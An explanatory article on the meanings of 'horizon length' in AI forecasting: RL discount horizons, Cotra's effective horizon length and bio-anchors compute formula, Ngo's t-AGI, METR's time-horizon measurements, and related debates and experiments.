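# Horizon length in AI forecasting before time horizons were measured

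## What does "horizon length" mean in AI forecasting?

"Horizon length" refers to several different lengths of time in the training and testing of AI systems. In reinforcement learning, it is how far ahead a system takes rewards into account. In AI forecasting, it has meant how much experience a system must go through before feedback is informative and, more recently, how long a task the system can finish. All three are given in seconds, hours or months, so a figure for one is easily mistaken for a figure for another.

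The best-known figures come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and found that the length of task agents complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Two earlier writers used durations to describe AI without such measurements. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a horizon length one input to an estimate of the computation needed to train an AI system that would change the world economy. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed grading AI systems by how long a human expert can work on a task and still do worse than the AI.

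### Models, data and computation

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a program sets these numbers by giving the model an example, scoring the output, shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeating this many times.

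Every repetition requires arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a training run is its training compute. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or, by analogy, a brain. PaLM, a Google language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a May 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters tend to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁷ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10²⁴.

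Larger models can do more, but they also need more training data. Researchers estimate how much more with a scaling law, an equation fitted to training runs of many sizes. In the version Cotra used, data grow as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) cites later measurements on language models, which imply that data should grow roughly in proportion to parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so by the later measurements a model with ten times the parameters needs about a hundred times the training compute.

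The kind of data matters as well as the amount, and two kinds of training come up often. Language models start with pretraining by next-token prediction. The model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, guesses the next token, and immediately gets a score for its guess. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens this way. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a 2025 blog post from a group that forecasts AI, gives a loose guess that next-token prediction makes up 90 per cent of the tasks in AI training, because such tasks are cheap and easy to grade.

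In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment and receives rewards, such as points in a video game or a pass on a test. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This is harder when the reward is delayed. A system learning the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes and receive a reward only at the end, based on whether it won. The training procedure then has to determine which of its many moves contributed to the result.

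Comparing such different kinds of experience requires a common unit of time, the subjective second. This is the amount of data a model processes that corresponds to one second of human activity, regardless of how long the model takes. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is three or four words of text. A model that reads 3,000 words in one second of real time has gone through about 1,000 subjective seconds. By the same measure, Cotra estimated that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amounted to about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

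The forecasts are about transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a May 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra defined this as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five or so. AGI usually means a program that can do everything a human can do, about as well as a human can. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. AGI still has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and at New Year 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, disputed a claim that an existing model already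 met that definition.

### The discount horizon

The oldest technical sense of "horizon" here belongs to reinforcement learning. A system that acts over many steps collects many rewards, and its designers have to decide how much a later reward counts against an earlier one. They do it with a discount factor, g, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Training then tries to make this sum as large as possible:

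R₁ + g·R₂ + g²·R₃ + g³·R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With g near 0 the system is short-sighted, and with g near 1 it gives distant rewards nearly full weight. The scheme is older than machine learning: Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trace it to a 1937 model of discounted utility by the economist Paul Samuelson.

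To turn g into a horizon, suppose every step brings a reward of 1, forever. The discounted sum is 1 + g + g² + g³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). The endless future is therefore worth the same as 1/(1 − g) steps at full value, and this number of steps is called the discount horizon. It is 100 steps for g = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for g = 0.999. Rewards lose value gradually rather than all at once at the horizon. With g = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and one 5,000 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent.

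Fedus and colleagues also interpret the discount factor g as the probability that the episode continues for one more step. The average episode then lasts 1/(1 − g) steps. A system with a low discount factor behaves as if the episode might end at any moment.

Designers have a mathematical and a practical reason to keep g below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a g below 1 keeps the total finite in a task that never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded, and that proofs that learning methods converge rely on this. *POMRL* (2022), a study of systems that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, found that the best planning horizon is shorter when data are scarce, because errors in the model would spoil a longer plan.

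A horizon measured in steps can be converted to seconds if we know how often the system acts. Cotra told Filan that the discount rates in Atari game-playing systems of 2015 implied a horizon of 7 seconds, and that by 2020 the horizon was 5 to 10 minutes for the more complex games Dota and StarCraft. Her own report gives about 2 minutes for OpenAI's Dota system, so these numbers are rough. Either way, the horizon was well short of a whole game of Dota, which takes around 20 minutes, and the system still beat human players. Cotra attributed this to very strong fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. Designers choose the discount horizon, and it need not match the length of the task.

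Papers define horizon length differently and use similar terms for different quantities. Hilton and colleagues define horizon length h by g = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where g is the discount factor. This gives 1,999 steps for g = 0.999, about twice the usual figure. Fedus and colleagues use "effective horizon" for how far ahead the discount factor makes an agent look, but Cotra's "effective horizon length" is a different quantity.

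### Three quantities and one bug

Cotra (2020) defines the effective horizon length of a training problem as the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before one can tell whether a small change to the model helps or hurts.

Ngo (2023) calls a whole system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task.

The measured time horizon, from Kwa and colleagues (2025), is a test result. It is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.

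Cotra's quantity is the least intuitive of these, but it helps to ask, as she suggested to Filan, what counts as one data point. It may be a single word for a language model, a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answers at the back of the book. Her quantity depends partly on the discount horizon but also, as Hilton and colleagues point out, on how rare and noisy the rewards are.

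Suppose now that a skilled programmer needs two hours to fix a certain bug. What does each quantity have to do with it?

The effective horizon length here depends on how the model is trained. If it learns by predicting the next token of code, it gets feedback after every token, and the horizon may be a second or less. If it attempts whole repairs and gets a single pass or fail at the end of each, the horizon could be the full two hours, or 7,200 subjective seconds. Rewards along the way would shorten it again. In 2020, Cotra suggested basing such rewards on whether the code runs without errors, whether it passes its tests, and how a human reviewer rates it. In her formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon, so with everything else equal, going from 1 second to 7,200 would increase training compute by nearly four orders of magnitude. The horizon does not determine whether the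 finished model can fix the bug, since a model trained entirely on short problems might manage it.

A two-hour AGI would have to beat most experts at most of the cognitive work they can do in two hours, in law and medicine as well as in programming, so whether a system can fix one bug hardly affects whether it qualifies. The time limit applies only to the humans. In the discussion under his post, Ngo says that the comparison is between what AI can do in any amount of time and what people can do in a limited time.

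For the measured time horizon, two hours is the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues put o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at about 110 minutes, measured in human working time rather than o3's running time. Their fitted curve therefore gives o3 slightly less than an even chance on a two-hour task. They also found that the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50 per cent figure, which would put o3 at roughly 18 to 28 minutes. One of their test tasks, a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, takes people 9 minutes. A typical task of that length should be well within o3's reach, but this bug may not be typical, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models.

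These quantities are sometimes mixed together in practice. The AI Futures Project quotes Cotra's full definition when explaining why METR's graph looks as it does, and mentions only in a footnote that its own definition of a horizon is somewhat different.

### Timeline, 2020–2026

- July 2020: Cotra dates the part of her draft report that treats effective horizon lengths from one subjective second to several subjective years as plausible.
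- May 2021: In the interview with Filan, she ranks the effective horizon length as the second most important input to her model, after the computing power of the brain.
- May 2022: Epoch AI publishes its illustrated guide to the report.
- January 2023: Hilton and colleagues vary the horizon in a toy reinforcement-learning problem and measure how much extra training a longer one requires.
- By mid-May 2023: Ngo posts his definition of t-AGI. He writes that he had formulated the framework two years before but never shared it widely.
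- 19 March 2025: METR announces its time-horizon measurements.
- 2025: The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend in forecasting when AI will code as well as the best humans.
- January 2026: Planned Obsolescence argues that the field needs clearer milestones than "AGI". From about the same time comes Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report. It relays a critic's finding that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

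## What is effective horizon length, and how does it enter a compute estimate?

Cotra included effective horizon length in her estimate of training compute because two training problems can require models of the same size but vastly different amounts of experience.

She worked out the estimate in a long draft from July 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released it, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and warned that the draft might contain errors. A few of its printed numbers do have minor errors, but these don't change its main results.

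### The perturbation test

In the definition that the AI Futures Project quotes, effective horizon length is the average amount of data needed to tell, "with a given level of confidence", whether a small change to a partly trained model's parameters helps or hurts its performance. One can test this by running the original model and a changed copy on the training problem and comparing their scores. At first, any difference could easily be luck, so the comparison has to continue until luck is an unlikely explanation. Training consists of a very long series of small changes, so the effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to learn whether one of them was worth making.

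Several features of a problem make the test slower. One is sparse true feedback, as in a game where the only result is a win or a loss at the end. Designers can add a substitute signal along the way, such as a running score or a human rating, but a noisy or biased substitute tracks the real goal poorly, so it takes more data to tell a good change from a bad one.

Delay also matters, because if a change makes a model choose better research projects, the benefit may not show until the projects are finished. But only the model's own experience counts towards the horizon. Cotra points out that a model might act briefly at the start and then stop, while its actions play out in a simulated environment that takes much less compute to run than the model does. The effective horizon could then be fairly short even if the wait is long.

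The test also takes longer because results vary by chance. Suppose the original model wins half its games and the changed version would win 60 per cent in the long run. Each version must play about 200 games before that gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the changed version would win only 51 per cent, each must play about 20,000 games.

Finally, some situations are rare but important. If a change to a driving system affects only how it handles black ice, and black ice turns up once in 10,000 hours, most of the driving data contain no information about whether the change was good, however quickly and precisely the system is scored.

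These features explain why reinforcement learning tends to have longer effective horizons than text prediction, although both vary considerably between problems. They also explain why the horizon can differ from the length of the task. For a model that reads a sentence and answers a true-or-false question about it, Epoch AI suggests the horizon might be the length of the sentence. For a model that handles customer-service calls, Cotra considers a whole call, perhaps a few minutes, a cautious estimate. Her best guess is much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, where the horizon is close to a single token. The right reply also usually depends on what the customer has just said, not on how the call will end.

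As the win-rate example shows, the length of the test depends on the size of the change and the level of confidence required, and the definition specifies neither. In her worked examples, Cotra sets the horizon to about the length of one informative stretch of experience, such as an hour of play for a model that is learning how to learn video games. The number of such stretches comes from other terms in her formula. The loose definition matters little as long as the same standard applies to every problem, because a stricter standard would lengthen every horizon by a similar factor, and the constant that links model size to data would have to shrink to match what existing models need.

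### The formula

Cotra's estimate is a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters in the model.
- K and a are constants that turn the number of parameters into a number of data points.

A data point here is one effective horizon's worth of experience. F × H is the computation needed to go through one data point, and K × P^a is the number of data points needed. Doubling H doubles the computation per data point without changing the number of data points, so it doubles the total. The formula assumes that real training behaves this way, which experiments would need to test.

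Cotra bases F on the human brain, which in her central estimate does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guesses that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

She gets P from F by looking at existing neural networks, which typically do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. She thinks 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second would be enough for a model to keep up with a person. A synapse fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second, and people read about four words a second. Human reaction times, which range from 250 milliseconds down to about 100 for fighter pilots and the best video-game players, would require 4 to 10 passes per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would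 have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

Cotra settles on a ratio of about 30, which puts P at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The ratio reflects a pattern among existing networks, but she notes that Google's GShard is an exception. It uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each forward pass, so it has far more parameters than its computation would suggest.

An error in F affects training compute twice, because P is derived from F. If the model needs ten times the computation per second, it also gets ten times the parameters, and with a = 0.8 it needs about six times as many data points, so training compute rises about 63-fold. Making H ten times longer raises training compute exactly tenfold. But H has a wider range than F, and the values Cotra considered span nine orders of magnitude. In the 2020 draft, she called H her biggest source of uncertainty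 for estimates of this kind.

The exponent a is also uncertain, and for a model this large, small changes to it greatly change the number of data points. In the discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a reader calculated that an exponent of 0.3 would cut that number to about 10⁷ and an exponent of 1.6 would raise it to about 10²⁴. The person replying still thought an exponent of 1 was more than 50 per cent likely, and said the dispute was really about the horizon term, which the reader had put at about 10⁵.

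### Three ranges for the horizon

Cotra divided the plausible values of H into short, medium and long ranges, each covering three orders of magnitude, and made a separate estimate for each. She admits the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The bottom of the short range, 1 subjective second, was close to the shortest horizons in machine learning at the time. The top of the long range, about 32 years, is longer than it took our ancestors to grow up and have children.

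Within each range, she uses a log-uniform distribution for H. In the short range, for example, H is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 seconds as between 10 and 100. The median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which for the short range is √(1 × 1,000), or about 32 seconds.

The draft gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which must be a slip. That number is the median of the medium range. A long range starting there would cover four and a half orders of magnitude instead of three, and its median would be about two months, while Cotra gives about one year. Starting at 1,000,000 seconds gives the right width and median, and Epoch AI uses that figure in its guide.

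To see what the ranges imply, we can take F = 10¹⁶ and P = 3 × 10¹⁴, with K = 1,700 and a = 0.8 from Cotra's video-game example below. P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. Multiplying that by F gives about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP per subjective second of horizon, which is then multiplied by H.

| Range | H, in subjective seconds | Median H | Formula at median H | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's figure |
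|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁷ FLOP |

The formula gives results 2 to 20 times higher than Cotra's medians. The two need not agree, because she gave F, P, K, a and H each a probability distribution and combined the distributions instead of multiplying central values. Epoch AI's guide, written with feedback from Cotra, gives medians that differ from those in her draft by a factor of ten for the short and long ranges, so the medians are best read as orders of magnitude.

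Even with a horizon of one second, the formula requires 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, while Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and age 32. The difference comes mostly from data. A person learns from one lifetime of experience. If a network of this size learned as inefficiently as the networks of 2020, it would need 6.5 × 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about 20 million years. With a horizon of one year, it would need about 650 trillion years. Nobody could train such a model in real time. Cotra expects that it would have to run thousands of forward passes per second, so that an attempt lasting a few subjective years, such as writing a novel or trying to prove a theorem, might take a few hours.

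Her distributions also have long tails, and the short-horizon one extends down to amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought such low values were unlikely, since some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. She ruled out everything below about 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for DeepMind's StarCraft system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The correction removed about 10 per cent of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5 per cent of the medium and long ones.

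### Learning to learn a video game

Cotra applied the formula to the smaller problem of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. This is meta-learning, in which training produces a model that is good at learning new things.

This could have a long horizon under the perturbation test. Suppose a small change makes the model learn slightly faster. Its first few moves in a new game will be no better than the original model's, because neither has learned anything about the game yet. Both have to play for a while before the faster learner does better. People usually need several hours to get good at a new game, and Cotra assumed an effective horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds.

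For the size of the model, she looked at animals. There is good evidence that mice can learn complex behaviours, and the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. A mouse brain has about 10¹² synapses, which she takes to mean about 10¹² FLOP per second. She guessed that the model would need to be about a tenth of that size, with F = 10¹¹ and about 3 × 10⁹ parameters. The calculation is then:

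3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price she called optimistic for 2020, training would cost about $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had trained such a model, since one that learns video games would be worth so little. She also noted that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but had mostly handled tasks that take people less than a minute and don't require them to learn anything new.

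The calculation printed in the draft raises F (10¹¹) to the power 0.8, but the formula uses P (3 × 10⁹). As printed, it gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion. The stated answer of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP follows only from using P, so the error is in the printed expression, not the result.

Most of the cost comes from the horizon. The model needs about 65 billion data points, each an hour long, which adds up to more than seven million subjective years of play. If one second were enough to tell a better learner from a worse one, the same number of data points would cost about $65,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the one-hour figure, which Cotra assumed from how long people take to learn games and did not measure on any model.

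At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP would have cost $100 trillion in 2020, so any date she forecast depended on cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets.

### When a problem has many horizons

So far, H has been a single number for a whole problem, but most problems involve skills that operate over different lengths of time. A StarCraft player needs reflexes at every moment, tactics several times a game, and a strategy for the whole game. A language model has to get the grammar right within a sentence and keep a character's name the same throughout a novel.

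Cotra combines these into one horizon by taking an average, weighted by how many data points each skill requires. Her illustration is a simulated body with many muscles to control. The model has to learn how to move, which is complicated but gives feedback at every step. It also has to learn which way to go, and the only reward is for moving left for 10,000 steps. If learning to move takes N data points and learning the direction takes M, the effective horizon in steps is:

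H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

Suppose N is 10 million. "Keep going left" is a very simple rule, so M might be only 100, which gives an average horizon of 1.1 steps. If M were 1 million, the average would be about 910 steps. The horizon therefore depends on both the length of the longest skill and how much there is to learn at that length. Cotra was unsure how far the example applies to real training, because it is hard to say what share of a model's capacity goes to each skill, or whether that question makes sense.

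She had heard three views about how the data for a transformative model would divide. On one view, nearly all the difficulty lies in predicting what comes next, with feedback at every step. A model that does this well would need little further training for anything else, so the average horizon would stay short.

Another view is that some fixed share of the data, perhaps 1 or 10 per cent, must go to long-horizon skills such as learning a new job over several months. Even a small share dominates the average. If 1 per cent of data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average horizon is about 3.7 days. Spreading the data evenly over every power of ten from 1 second to 1 billion seconds raises the average to about three and a half years. Cotra leaned towards this view when she began her research but ended up very uncertain.

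The remaining view is a compromise in which practice on short skills only partly helps with longer ones. In Cotra's simple model of this view, a share q of the data points last 1 second, a share q of the remainder last 10 seconds, a share q of what then remains last 100 seconds, and so on up to 100 million seconds. The rest last 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years.

She reports that q = 0.2 gives an effective horizon of about 4.4 years and q = 0.8 gives about 15 minutes. The rows below for q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 come from the same calculation.

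| q | Share of data points lasting 32 years | What they add to the average | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 23 days | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 0.00005% | 8.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.0000001% | 1 second | 9 seconds |

The average is very sensitive to q because each step to a longer timescale makes the data points ten times longer but leaves only a fraction 1 − q of the data still to be allocated. The contribution to the average therefore changes by a factor of 10 × (1 − q) at each step, which is 8 for q = 0.2 and 2 for q = 0.8. Going from 1 second to 1 billion takes nine steps, so the final group of data points adds 2⁹ seconds (512) when q = 0.8 and 8⁹ seconds (about 134 million) when q = 0.2, about 260,000 times as much. At q = 0.9 the factor is 1, and longer timescales stop dominating the average.

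With the same F, P, K and a as before, q = 0.2 implies about 9 × 10³⁸ FLOP of training compute and q = 0.8 implies about 6 × 10³³. Both values of q represent partial transfer from short skills to long ones, and it would be hard to choose between them by intuition. Cotra's spreadsheet for the model lets the user choose q.

### The genome anchor

One way to limit the amount of long-horizon data is to ask how much evolution had to learn over long horizons. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes (7.5 × 10⁸ bytes) of information, which is tiny compared with the brain it helps to build. Evolution searched among genomes rather than adjusting each connection in the brain separately. Based on this comparison, Cotra's genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the genome, about 400,000 times fewer than in her main estimates.

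The genome anchor has only a long-horizon version. Epoch AI explains that it assumes training has the same structure as evolution, where feedback on a genome is sparse. A small mutation proves useful or harmful only through the lives of the animals that carry it. Cotra therefore lets H range from about 1 to 32 years, with a central value of about 5 years.

This is longer than the 1-year median of her long range, but the genome anchor's median is only about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than 30,000 times lower, because it requires far fewer data points. By the formula, 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters need about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, compared with 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for the full-sized network. Multiplying the central values gives about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, again higher than the median from her full distributions.

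The genome anchor, taken literally, implies that researchers could soon design a network with under a billion parameters that does as much computation as a brain. Cotra was very sceptical of this. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations per second, whereas parameters in ordinary networks take part in about a thousand at most. Researchers would probably have to work out how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good, and even then the usual training methods might fail to find the right parameter values.

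She found it more plausible that the network could be an ordinary one, with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and that the genome would indicate only how many of its data points have to be long. This gives an estimate of the fixed share in the long-horizon view above. If 2 × 10¹⁰ of the 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points last about 5 years and the rest last a second, the average horizon is about an hour and a half. A model could then have some skills that take years to test and still have an effective horizon in the lower part of the medium range.

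Cotra still had doubts. Mice have about as much DNA as people do, so if genome size set the amount of long-horizon data, a mouse-like model that learns new video games should need about 7.5 × 10⁸ data points of one hour each. She put the cost at $2.25 million, though her numbers multiply to $2.7 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, and they had tried meta-learning without producing such a model. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

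The low price assumes one data point per parameter, which Cotra's other estimates do not. The formula with K = 1,700 and a = 0.8 requires about 29 data points per parameter for a model of this size, which raises the cost to about $77 million. At that cost, the lack of such a model in 2020 is much weaker evidence, since Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent $200 million on the same goal.

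## Does learning longer tasks take proportionately more training?

In Cotra's formula, a training problem with a horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as much compute. This matters for forecasts only if transformative AI has to learn something with a long horizon. Cotra argued that it probably does, but also gave several reasons why researchers might find a way around the problem.

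### Why transformative AI might need long horizons

Cotra thinks a transformative model, meaning a single model that makes the economy grow ten times faster, would have to take over a wide range of jobs or greatly speed up research and development. To take over jobs, it would have to learn new skills at work about as quickly as a person. To speed up research, it would have to absorb new ideas in a field moving too fast for human researchers to teach it. Either way, it would need to learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as people do.

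Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters in training, learns far less efficiently than people do. Professional StarCraft and Dota players usually train for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI Five on 7,000 subjective years of Dota. Cotra suggested that people use reasoning and rules of thumb to decide what to learn from an experience, whereas gradient descent makes the same kind of update for every data point. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that they would soon write by hand a learning algorithm that could match people.

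A later comparison by Hilton and colleagues supports this step. They extrapolated their Dota results to an infinitely large model and crudely estimated that it would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level. However, their models were all trained from scratch, and they expected the gap to be smaller for pretrained models.

If nobody can write an efficient learner by hand, training has to produce one through meta-learning, as in Cotra's video-game example. The effective horizon then depends on how long it takes to tell which of two slightly different models learns better.

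To estimate that, Cotra looked at evolution. Many animals can learn things their ancestors never encountered, and dogs can train for months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She inferred that natural selection had improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, which lasted several months or years on average. So her starting guess was that comparing two learners would also take months or years. She used evolution here only to estimate the length of a data point. A separate estimate in her report, based on all the computation evolution did, has a much higher median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

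This kind of training might put many copies of a model in rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate over episodes lasting several subjective years.

The step from evolution to AI training seems the weakest. Natural selection could only test an animal's ability to learn through its survival and reproduction, but researchers can test a model on tasks that take an hour or a minute. Cotra did this when she gave the video-game learner a one-hour horizon. We don't know whether a model chosen for how well it learns in an hour would also be good at learning over months. Cotra called generation length a "naive" default and said the real horizon could be much shorter.

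### How researchers might shorten the horizon

One way to avoid waiting for a distant result is to train on a person's judgement instead. Small children brush their teeth because adults approve, and adults approve because brushing benefits the children years later. A model could likewise imitate experts or learn from people's ratings of its actions. Ratings would work especially well if predicting them took a much smaller model than acting well. A modest number of ratings could then train the small model, which would score far more of a large model's attempts than people could.

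Researchers could also turn a long-horizon problem into a series of short ones. Someone deciding whether to sell a company might consider what it is worth, how many customers it could gain, and whether the offer is good. A model could learn to take short reasoning steps like these, work through a long chain of them, and then learn to produce the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. A search through possible moves improved on the network's first choice, and the network then learned to imitate the search.

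Some skills may carry over to longer tasks without extra training. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on increasingly large arithmetic problems would eventually learn the rules, and could then add numbers far longer than any in its training data. People can also plan for periods much longer than a generation.

Even if a model has to practise some skills over long periods, it may not need many examples, as with "keep going left" in Cotra's example of the simulated body. Some work also comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist may spend hours or days learning about a company before deciding whether to invest, and a model could do this well without being able to maintain a professional relationship for years.

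Cotra thought these techniques would take time to develop. She considered them more likely to reduce the effective horizon to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and said that a more accurate version of her model would assign more probability to short horizons in later years.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, thinks models will need much less training on long tasks than Cotra and others expect. In the discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he says they have in mind a training requirement of something like 10³⁶ FLOP, while he has in mind something like 10²⁹. He attributes the difference to their belief that a model needs a great deal of training on long tasks to be good at them. He expects that developers can train a model mostly on shorter tasks and then do "a bit of fine-tuning on longer tasks",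 which means training it further, usually on much less data.

Under Cotra's formula, a developer could do an enormous amount of long-horizon training, by any ordinary standard, without changing the order of magnitude of the total training compute. Her full-sized model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. Suppose nearly all of them last one second but 7.5 billion last a day. The day-long data points would add up to about 20 million years of experience but only double the training compute.

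The horizon can explain only part of the disagreement. With Cotra's central values, 10³⁶ FLOP corresponds to an effective horizon of about 43 hours. Reducing the horizon to one second lowers the total to 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 65 times Kokotajlo's figure. That reduction accounts for about five of the seven orders of magnitude between the two figures. The other two would have to come from other differences, such as a smaller model or less data per parameter.

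Ngo agrees with Cotra in the post itself. He cites her report for the claim that training on long tasks takes much more compute, and adds that it also takes more real-world time, so developers can't gather as much data. This second problem is worst for tasks that involve other people or physical experiments, which developers can't speed up as they can a simulated game.

One could argue that GPT-3 supports Kokotajlo, because it learned to answer questions, translate and write simple code with a horizon length of one token, by predicting one token at a time. An objection is that a horizon length belongs to a task rather than a model, and GPT-3 can attempt many tasks. Placing a comma and summarising a page have different horizons even when the same model does both. The formula also needs H to represent how hard a task is to learn. If H came only from pretraining, the formula would predict the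 same date for a model that can summarise text and one that can work as a personal assistant, provided both had the same kind of pretraining.

Cotra's definition avoids part of this difficulty by giving each training problem its own horizon, which can be short for GPT-3's pretraining and long for training a personal assistant directly. Assigning the horizon to the training problem rather than the task makes no difference if developers train a model directly on the task they care about, but it does when pretraining on one problem teaches skills useful for another. The formula has no separate term for this transfer, so a forecaster can represent it only by choosing a lower average H.

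GPT-3's success at short tasks therefore doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides would expect it. If a model trained mostly on short tasks could do much longer ones after little extra training, that would be evidence for Kokotajlo's view. Models that kept failing at long tasks until developers trained them extensively on such tasks would be evidence for Cotra's.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

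Testing whether the training data needed grows in proportion to the horizon requires changing the horizon and keeping everything else the same. Hilton and colleagues did this in a toy task. They also trained models of many sizes on three simple video games from the Procgen collection and on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, but they didn't vary the horizon in those games.

In the toy task, the model has to identify a handwritten digit at each step. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next digit is random and doesn't depend on the previous answer, so the best training procedure would judge each answer only by its own reward. Hilton and colleagues deliberately used a worse procedure, which also gave each answer credit for later rewards. They set the discount horizon, h, to values from 1 to 256 steps. Increasing h made it harder to tell which answers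 had earned the rewards, but the digits remained just as easy to recognise.

With h = 100, for example, an answer's score depends mostly on whether the model identifies later digits correctly, which the answer did nothing to affect. This adds noise to the gradient, the estimate of how to change the model's parameters. Hilton and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the variance of the gradient:

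Variance = S + C × (h + 1/h − 2)

S is the noise that comes with the task, C is the noise from crediting the wrong answers, and neither depends on h. When h = 1, the expression in brackets is zero and only S remains. When h is large, it grows almost exactly in proportion to h. A training procedure can compensate for three times the variance by averaging over three times as many examples, so the number of examples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

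The experiments fitted this prediction well. Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits a model had to see before it reached 99 per cent accuracy, across models that differed in size by up to a factor of 512. The count rose roughly in a straight line with h, starting from a value well above zero. The fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At very short horizons the count fell as h increased, and the researchers suspected that poorly chosen training settings caused this.

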